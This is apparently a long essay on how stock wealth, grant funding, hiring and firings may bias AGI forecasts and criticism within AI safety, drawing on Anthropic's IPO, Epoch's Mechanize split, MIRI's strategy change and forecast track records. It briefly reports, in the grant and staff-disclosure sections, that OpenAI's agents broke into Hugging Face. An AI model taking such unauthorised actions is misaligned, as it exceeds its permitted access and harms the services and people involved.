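Anthropic's leaders seem to worry that money could affect their employees' judgment. Mills (2026) reported in an earlier *Scoop* that Amodei had questioned whether newer staff were joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was new since their time, though candidates had described it online in 2025.

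Asking candidates how they would feel if safety required the company's stock to go to zero is a poor way to screen them. One candidate admitted that they wouldn't be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Others can read about this and prepare a better one. Some candidates already pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching because a job offer can raise their salary by $200,000, so a person who cares only about money has a strong incentive to hide it. The question is also about what someone would sacrifice for safety, so an applicant could answer it perfectly and still be far too confident that AGI is near.

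Marcus (2026), in *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy*, wasn't bothered by the question itself, but he contrasted it with the company's "big plans" and warned that small investors and pension funds could bear the losses. If staff are supposed to accept that their shares might become worthless, it is fair to ask whether buyers have been told this as clearly.

Anthropic also tries to give some power to people who own no shares in the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees elect a majority of the board and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. They have the most to lose if the share price falls, although the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes.

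US law bars employees from trading on important information that their company hasn't made public, so a researcher who sees an unreleased model do something astonishing can't legally buy more shares before the announcement. But the law doesn't require her to mention the shares she already owns when she predicts AGI on a podcast, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rule that does. Listeners can usually find out where she works, but not how much stock she holds or whether she plans to sell it soon.

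## What changes when AI safety is funded by AI company wealth?

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised much of their stock to charity, and some of it will probably pay for AI safety work outside the company. Grants to researchers who own no AI stock could then depend on Anthropic's share price.

### From shares to grants

The table values the promised stock at the $83 listing price, using share counts and estimates given by Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

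| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | When most of it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their stock | $112 billion | Each co-founder | By November 2027, with some from about May |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges, plus the shares Anthropic adds to match them | $66 billion | Mainly the employees | Spring 2027 |

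The largest of these amounts is also the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders would lose little control by giving the stock away. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder who gives away 98% of their shares can still help direct the special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

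About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each share that newer staff pledge. Many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors recommend grants later. US law sets no annual minimum for payments from these accounts, so the money may take years to reach a charity.

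The Public Benefit Fund is unusually sensitive to the share price because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to it for every 50% rise in value, starting at about $124.50 a share. A 50% rise could more than double the fund, from $70 billion to about $148 billion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). When Anthropic announced the plan, it hadn't said who would run the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). It has since promised more details in the coming months.

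At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and appoints its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the stake at about $130 billion, which matches OpenAI's $500 billion valuation of October 2025. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. OpenAI said in 2025 that the foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health research and technical work on "AI resilience", but didn't say how much would go to each. Some of the resilience money could pay for AI safety work. A grantee that criticized OpenAI would then be criticizing a company that its funder controls.

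### How much will go to AI safety?

Nobody has publicly reserved any of the Anthropic money for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address. It explains that safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value. Dario Amodei has presented the founders' pledge mainly as an answer to extreme concentration of wealth.

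The company's smaller commitments follow the same pattern. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The commitment closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so similar campaigns will need other funding.

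Employees are a more likely source of safety grants. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Early staff also tend to own the most stock and get the most generous donation match. But many of them have ties to effective altruism, whose supporters also give to global health and animal welfare. Charities in both fields are already preparing for this money.

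Even a small share of AI company wealth would greatly increase funding for AI safety. Stan reports that Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. If 2.5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on it in 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a similar estimate of at least $37 billion a year from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Both projections depend on AI companies keeping their high valuations.

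The money may also come late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire research staff. If they are right, most of the founders' shares could still be in lock-up when it appears, and new organizations would have almost no time to spend the proceeds. A one-year delay would matter little to someone whose median forecast is 2038.

### How a share price could influence a forecast

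If investors come to expect AGI sooner, AI shares rise, donors who own them can give more, and safety groups use the extra grants to hire people. Those groups then need the donors to stay rich to pay their staff. If a group later finds that AI progress has stalled, and investors believe it, the donors will have less money and less reason to give quickly. The group's director therefore has a motive to doubt the finding or leave it out of the next report.

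Stan also argues that funding for independent checks on AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for example, OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

That value can change quickly. In the first days of trading, Anthropic's share price fell from roughly $95 to $87.64, which cut the estimated value of the fund and the employee program from $156 billion to $144 billion. The $12 billion loss was more than ten times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, although only a small part of it might ever have gone to the field.

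But a single safety group has little financial reason to protect the share price. Suppose its report lowers the price by 1%, and that donors would otherwise have spent 5% of all the promised Anthropic stock on AI safety, evenly over 20 years. The field would lose about $6 million a year, and a group that receives 2% of the field's grants would lose about $125,000. Offending a donor who works at Anthropic and provides half the group's budget would be a much greater risk. So if AI wealth makes groups cautious, the cause is more likely to be their personal relationships with donors than concern for the share price.

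AI companies' share prices depend on sales and competition as well as progress toward AGI, so the safety field's budget could shrink even as AGI gets closer. Safety groups could also reduce their own funding by succeeding, since a law that slowed the leading companies would probably lower those companies' share prices. Campaigners for a pause who rely on AI wealth are advocating a policy that would make their donors poorer.

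Bass (2026), a commentator on Twitter, describes a self-reinforcing loop in which Anthropic's growth pays for more warnings about AI, the warnings make its models look more powerful, and the company grows further. The first step is plausible, because richer donors can fund more warnings. But the later steps depend on warnings attracting customers and investors more than they attract regulation, and he doesn't show that they do.

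### What these donors can offer

People who became rich from AI can pay for work that AI companies have little reason to fund. Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house partly because it helps the business. Evidence that a model is too dangerous to sell would hurt the business, at least in the short run, and so would a campaign to slow the whole industry. An employee who has sold her shares can fund either without lowering the value of her own investments. She also understands the technology better than most donors and may notice good projects sooner.

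New donors would also make the field less dependent on one foundation. In 2024 Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Open Philanthropy apologized to the groups affected and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. With hundreds of wealthy Anthropic employees as potential donors, a researcher would depend less on any one donor's opinions, because she could ask another if one turned her down. But if they all still hold Anthropic stock, a crash in its price would leave all of them with less to give at once. They could reduce that risk by selling when the lock-up ends and buying shares in other industries.

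Many of these donors also held their views before they had the money. Amodei wrote about his charitable giving on GiveWell's blog in 2010. In a 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei, then an ordinary OpenAI employee, said he worked mainly on safety.

However sincere the donors were early on, they aren't a representative group. People who think nobody should be building advanced AI mostly don't join AI companies, and some who come to think so leave, as Coxon did, before they own any of the stock. So those with shares to give away are more likely to believe that building advanced AI can be justified. Early employees probably also expected AI to become powerful sooner than most people did, since that gave them more reason to join. Their grants could spread both views by favoring people who already hold them, even if every donor is honest and no grantee changes her mind.

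### Conflicts at the grantmakers

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, already has ties to Anthropic. Michael Dickens, whose spending model appeared earlier, complained in 2024 that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy's staff might also profit from faster progress towards AGI. He was at least as worried about friendships between the two organizations' leaders, because he agreed with Caplan that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. He also thought Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund people trying to stop the AI companies.

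Questions about personal ties were reasonable. Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI grants for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has since joined the company. Open Philanthropy disclosed some of these ties in 2017, when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It said that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

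Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their stake into a nonprofit they haven't named in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The transfer addresses their own financial interest, but grantees still depend on Anthropic's share price. If the nonprofit funds AI safety, the field's budget will be tied to Anthropic more directly than before.

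Bass alleges that the nonprofit is Good Ventures' own foundation. He says the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, when it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. If the stake is that large and available for AI safety, it could cover Coefficient Giving's 2026 level of spending on the field for about seven years. But these figures come from one critic, who published them as part of a call for Congress to investigate Anthropic.

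His main conclusion is that METR can't judge Anthropic's models independently, because it relies on funders who need the company to succeed. This matters for timelines because METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing has already changed several people's forecasts. But in 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone and often criticizes Open Philanthropy, wrote that METR had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. Someone else in the same discussion, however, counted METR among Open Philanthropy's grantees. Habryka added that METR's caution made funding harder for others to get, because METR took up much of the money available from other donors.

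Other donors may have the same conflict. Jaan Tallinn, who finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. A group that turned down Coefficient Giving's money to avoid a link with Anthropic could end up with a similar link by accepting money from Tallinn's fund.

Grantmakers' usual remedies for conflicts of interest work better when the conflict is personal than when it comes from the foundation's endowment. A foundation can disclose a marriage, keep the person concerned out of the decision, or decline to make the grant. Habryka says that Christiano's Alignment Research Center did not receive Open Philanthropy funding because of a conflict of interest between Christiano and Cotra. Excluding one person doesn't remove a conflict that comes from the whole endowment, but the foundation can sell its AI company shares, or pay for several years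 in advance so that a grantee who publishes something unwelcome already has the money.

### Do grantees hold back?

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, denied that it wanted silence about AI companies. He wrote in late 2024 that the companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that several grantees regularly criticized them in official statements, though he thought this happened "too infrequently". He also said that Open Philanthropy funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental questions. He later posted examples of staff and grantees criticizing AI companies, but one reader questioned whether a writer on the list had received any Open Philanthropy money.

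Habryka thought grantees had learned to be more careful than that. In his view, Open Philanthropy didn't mind criticism of OpenAI, with which it had already fallen out, but criticizing Anthropic was "slightly risky". He believed grantees could safely mix praise and criticism of Anthropic, but couldn't safely tell it to stop. He didn't name any group that had lost a grant for criticizing Anthropic.

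Both accounts can be true, because a grantee may doubt that the donor is as tolerant as the staff who recommend her grant. In 2024 Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's description, that his decisions were having a "chilling effect" he hadn't intended. That exchange came after Good Ventures stopped funding areas such as the moral status of AI systems, which it agreed to fund again in 2025. The exchange wasn't about AGI timelines, but grantees could just as easily misjudge how tolerant a donor is on that subject.

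By the time Anthropic listed, many people in AI safety were openly criticizing it. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety signed a public statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards group, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

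The prospect of donations from Anthropic's staff hasn't stopped criticism from within the field. But staff can't donate most of that money before spring 2027, and the most outspoken critics may be people who never expected to receive any. Their criticism also assumes that AI is advancing dangerously fast, which is compatible with a high share price. A harder test would be whether a group that relied on AI wealth would publish findings that suggested progress was slowing.

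## Do hiring and organizational survival shape what people believe and say?

Selection can lead a safety organization to predict an earlier date for AGI than everyone else does if people who expect AGI soon apply more often, get hired a little more easily and stay a little longer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of capable researchers expect AGI within ten years. If they are three times as likely as other capable researchers to apply for safety jobs, they make up 43% of applicants. If employers are also twice as likely to accept them, they make up 60% of new staff. And if 10% of them leave each year, compared with 20% of their colleagues, they make up 73% of those who remain after five years.

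### Who gets in

MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, is one of the few employers to have published its researchers' timelines. MIRI (2024) polled most of them in the fall of 2023, using a definition of AGI from Metaculus. The median estimate was nine years until AGI, and the mean was 14.6. Most predicted under ten years, but one said 52. The median in that year's survey of AI researchers in general was about 24 years.

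The poll doesn't show whether MIRI's researchers expected AGI soon before they joined. But MIRI describes itself as a place for people who "share a loose set of intuitions" about the dangers ahead, and someone without those intuitions would have little reason to apply.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether employers ask about timelines, because employers rarely publish their interview questions or the views of people they reject. Anthropic's applicants remembered questions about safety and money, not about when AGI will arrive. Much of the selection in AI safety is informal. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he was choosing people for a new team, it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker with ties to effective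 altruism. To join the Alignment Forum, an online venue for research, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough.

Hiring from a social circle can narrow the range of views even if none of these employers cares about anyone's timeline. If most people in the circle expect AGI soon, most of the people hired from it will too. Employers can be choosier when more people compete for places, and applications to MATS, the mentoring program, rose about twentyfold in three years. Skeptics also choose to stay away. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard interpretability researcher, says academics used to be as suspicious of people in alignment as they might be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

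### The Epoch split

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, was an exception because it hired people who disagreed with much of the safety community. In April 2025 three of them, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI could learn to do people's jobs. It aimed to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. They estimated the potential market at $60 trillion a year, the world's total wages. Mechanize's investors included Jeff Dean of Google and Patrick Collison of Stripe.

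Only some of Mechanize's founders had long timelines, although people often describe them as the Epoch staff who did. In an Epoch podcast, Erdil and Barnett compared their median dates for the economy to grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's was about 35 years away, and Barnett thought Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch. Barnett's own was 10 to 15 years away, perhaps the shortest there. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had invested in Mechanize, interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil about their views, and the interview begins with the claim that AGI is another three decades away.

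All three founders doubted the usual arguments that AI will be catastrophic. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why their timelines still mattered to the decision to start the company. If superintelligence won't arrive until about 2045, automating ordinary work mostly makes people richer in the meantime. If it is only a few years away, the training data used for that automation could bring it sooner and leave less time to prepare. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with the founders but thinks starting the company made sense given what they believed.

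Many people in AI safety were angry. Adam Scholl called Mechanize's goal "one of the most harmful possible aims to pursue". The physicist Anthony Aguirre praised the founders' work at Epoch but saw Mechanize as another entrant in the race to AGI. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who had built tests of AI's abilities for the public good were now using that work to speed up AI. According to Barnett, a prominent effective altruist called him a "sellout and traitor". Fortune reported that social media users also questioned Epoch's integrity.

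Critics who accused Mechanize's founders of betrayal said they had taken money meant for AI safety and used the results for the opposite purpose. By one critic's count, Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $9 million. Barnett replied that Mechanize had separate funding, that it didn't plan to make meaningful use of anything he had built at Epoch, and that as far as he knew the grant had never mentioned slowing AI down. A critic thought the word "meaningful" was vague enough to allow a lot of use, but nobody in that exchange produced evidence that he had misused anything.

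It was also unclear whether the founders had ever been on the critics' side. Tao Lin, who had talked with them over several years, said they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to faster progress. "I don't feel betrayed," he wrote. Oliver Habryka disagreed and quoted a statement from three months earlier by Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, that AI risks deserved to be taken seriously. But Sevilla didn't join Mechanize.

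Sevilla also drew criticism. He had started Epoch partly to learn how dangerous AI was, and became less worried as he learned more. After the split he said he supported faster development, partly because his older relatives might not live to benefit otherwise. Some critics accused him of selfishness, and others asked whether Epoch should return money it had raised in 2023, when donors might have expected different views. Sevilla answered that people didn't need to share his views to use Epoch's work, and that *AI 2027* relied heavily on it.

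### Punished, or sorted into other jobs?

The Epoch case is better evidence of sorting than of punishment. The founders left by choice for a company with well-known investors. Erdil had argued publicly for long AGI timelines since at least November 2023, when he debated Kokotajlo and Cotra, and he kept his job at an organization funded by safety donors. In the podcast, he said he had since shortened his estimate for AI that could do any remote job from about 40 years to 30, because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. Someone under pressure to agree with his colleagues might have shortened it further.

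The critics condemned the founders mainly for what they did, not for when they expected AGI. They would not have objected to someone who expects AGI in 2060 and works on making it safe. Even so, a young researcher who saw the reaction might keep quiet about her doubts, especially about the danger, because colleagues might take them as a sign that she would leave for a similar company.

Some of the proposed remedies could have made this worse. One critic wanted forecasting groups to be more careful about whom they hired, since people would share less with a forecaster who might later use the information to speed up AI. An Epoch employee replied that this was likely to create an intellectual bubble. The critic then suggested hiring people with a range of views but agreeing on rules for what they could do afterwards, much as journalists with different politics all refuse bribes. But a rule strict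 enough to prevent another Mechanize would also put off applicants who think AI is fairly safe and so see no reason to accept it. Another person asked whether former OpenAI staff should likewise have to use what they learned there only in ways OpenAI approved of, which few people in AI safety would want.

The departures probably made the timelines of Epoch's remaining staff more alike. Barnett thought two colleagues had timelines close to his, so Epoch lost the person with the longest timelines but kept others near the short end. An outsider who compared Epoch's average forecast before and after April 2025 might see an earlier date and wrongly conclude that new evidence had changed people's minds.

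Optimists could also earn more by leaving than pessimists could. One commenter worried that optimists could easily find lucrative work that depended on their staying optimistic. A forecaster who decides that AI is fairly safe can start a company and own part of it, while one who decides that it is very dangerous can usually expect a grant or a nonprofit salary.

At OpenAI, people with the opposite view had been leaving. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff who focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized", and he suspected that many had quit because they thought AGI was close and the company wasn't ready. He said his last hopes had gone in November 2023, when three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. This is one former employee's account of his colleagues' motives. If he is right, an AI company lost people who were worried about AGI,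 much as a safety-funded nonprofit lost people who weren't, and both had fewer internal critics as a result. Departures like these separate people more reliably by how dangerous they think AGI is than by when they expect it.

### What staff may tell outsiders

Employees who stay may not be free to say what they know. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

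The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

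The dispute shows how much power an employer has over what outside evaluators hear, though it wasn't about AGI timelines and outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. Colleagues who don't know exactly why the three were dismissed have reason to tell METR less, and forecasters rely on METR for much of what they know about progress inside the companies.

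An AGI date did come up in the earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024. He had shared a document on preparedness with outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, OpenAI reportedly told him that the document was still sensitive because it had a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He says the company also told him that a major reason for firing him was a memo he had written about its security. Futurism reported that OpenAI told Business Insider it disagreed with how he described its work.

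Even on Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI objected to outsiders learning that it was planning for AGI by 2028, and didn't punish him for expecting AGI by then. If companies treat such dates as confidential, the public hears mainly from leaders who have permission to speak and from people who have left. Companies may also favor optimistic claims. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides.

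### When an organization changes course

An organization that has told donors and recruits for years that AGI is close may find it hard to say otherwise. MIRI's history suggests that change is possible. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment instead. In 2020 it announced that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

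In early 2024, MIRI announced another large change, making policy and public communication its top priorities and putting less emphasis on technical research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it expected. Shorter timelines were only a small part of the reason, because MIRI already expected AGI fairly soon, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some staff more pessimistic.

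MIRI spent much of the following year changing strategy. Its new technical governance team started with two people and hoped to reach between five and eight by the end of 2024 (Stewart, 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*). In a comment on the forum version of the announcement, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024), a supporter asked whether staff recruited for technical skill and optimism about alignment could do policy and outreach. Answering a question from Roko (2024), a member of the communications team said MIRI had looked quieter that year largely because of the work involved in the shift. By the end of 2024, MIRI had enough money for about two more years but was unsure what funding would follow (MIRI, 2024).

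MIRI's savings probably made the change easier. It hadn't run a fundraiser since 2019, so it could admit that its research had failed without asking donors for money at the same time. MIRI also included a footnote in its announcement describing the disagreement of Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research. She thought MIRI was better suited to research in the longer run, and that persuading scientists and AI companies was more promising than hoping for major regulation within three years.

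But MIRI changed its methods and kept its central beliefs that AGI could be close and would probably be disastrous. One reader warned that if alignment research later seemed to be going well, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other arguments. A supporter of the strategy replied that MIRI had other arguments besides the difficulty of alignment, and emphasized that difficulty because it thought it was real. Still, MIRI would find it much harder to give up this belief now than in 2020, because it has hired a communications team to spread it.

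### Who loses if the consensus moves?

Organizations differ in which change of forecast would hurt them. The table gives a rough judgment for each kind.

| Kind of organization | If most people came to expect AGI in 20 years or more | If most people came to expect AGI within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters known for early dates, such as the AI Futures Project | Less credibility and a smaller audience | More attention, but little time to use it |
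| Testers of current models, such as METR | Steady demand from companies and governments, but perhaps less from donors | More work than they could hire people to do |
| Campaigns for a halt, such as MIRI's | Less urgency, but more time to negotiate a treaty | A stronger argument, but little time to build support |
| Short training programs, such as MATS | Fewer applicants, each with a longer career ahead | A reason to take only people who are nearly ready to work |
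| Doctoral programs | More reason to enroll | Most new students would graduate too late |
| Outreach to high-school students | More reason to expand | Almost no reason to continue |

The earlier PhD example suggests how large these effects are. If the consensus median date for AGI moved from 2038 to 2030, each graduate would be worth about half as much to a donor who counts only work done before AGI. Someone who trains for ten weeks at the start of 2027 could expect about 7.3 working years before AGI instead of 12.4, or 41% less. If work is also worth three times as much when AGI arrives before 2032, the expected value of that person's work falls by only about a quarter.

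People who run programs that take years to produce results therefore have a reason to doubt short timelines, and those who run faster programs have a weaker reason to believe them. Yet shorter timelines don't seem to have hurt the slower programs much so far. Coefficient Giving's grants for recruiting and training, including university groups, were still large in 2025, after many people's timelines had shortened. Shorter timelines led donors to give more to the whole field, which could outweigh a smaller share for any one kind of work. A university department also has income from teaching and other research, so it could lose its safety students and stay open.

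If donors came to expect AGI much later, nearly all donor-funded safety groups could lose money, including those whose plans need decades. Outreach to students, for example, would make more sense if AGI were 30 years away, but donors might then feel less urgency and give the field far less. Most of these groups therefore have a financial interest in AGI not seeming remote, even though their plans assume different dates.

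Some groups have published later dates despite this interest. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his median to 2030, but that was a delay of only a few years, and funding for AI safety was still growing. Since 2020 most forecasts have moved earlier overall, so safety organizations haven't yet had to decide what to tell their donors after a long slowdown.

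## Can the effect of incentives be separated from honest belief?

Almost everyone who works on AI safety or AI forecasting has some reason to prefer one date for AGI over another, so pointing out a person's motive does little to show whether their forecast is honest. A more useful approach is to look for patterns that exaggeration would produce and honest belief would not. For example, if money had led insiders to exaggerate, they should have predicted faster AI progress than actually occurred.

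### Forecasts checked against events

The best data come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and climate. Yudkowsky suspected its superforecasters of telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

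| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their 2.3% estimate for the olympiad is lower than the 5% or more that a reader had calculated from the tournament's full report. The superforecasters also far underestimated the cost of training runs. The experts had more of a stake in the field, but they did not overestimate its progress.

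However, experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and there they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and in AI the optimistic forecasts happened to be closer to the truth. Their better score on AI is therefore weak evidence that they were unbiased.

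The tournament's scores also don't separate people paid by AI companies from everyone else. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from AI company employees, academic economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. Scoring those forecasts as the years pass would allow a direct comparison between AI company employees and the other groups.

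The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, already offers partial evidence. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that industry professionals' forecasts didn't differ systematically from those of computer scientists, economists or policy professionals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Working in the industry doesn't by itself seem to lead people to forecast early dates. Running a company might, or the leaders might know more than the panel did.

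The panel was too cautious on at least one question. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Little more than a year after that forecast, in November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

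### Insiders who were too early

Some people with a stake did expect too much. The scenario *AI 2027* had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that month that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out in April. That was about half the increase in the scenario.

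Other forecasts use METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. He thought such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes.

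According to Forethought, Amodei, who needed to raise money for his company, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. 2026 is nearly over and such AI hasn't arrived, but his forecast also covers 2027.

Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in both directions within two months. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. After Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed over 100 hours. In November, METR found horizons of up to 27 hours. The tasks had changed and the year isn't over, but her first forecast looks better than the revised one. In an informal poll, METR staff had put the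 chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026 at 68%, and of passing 32 hours at 29%. Those estimates also look about right.

These errors are not all in the same direction, and most are smaller than the superforecasters' errors about AI. But a forecaster who wants to be believed has good reason to be careful about next year's benchmarks, which anyone can check. She could forecast those accurately and still skew her date for AGI.

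### Why accurate capability forecasts don't give a date for AGI

METR's latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software. The 27-hour figure is for public models on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the new tasks too, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress each way, so it makes little difference to forecast dates.

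How well the trend carries over to other work matters far more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer with little background on the project, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

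METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below" it a year ago. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

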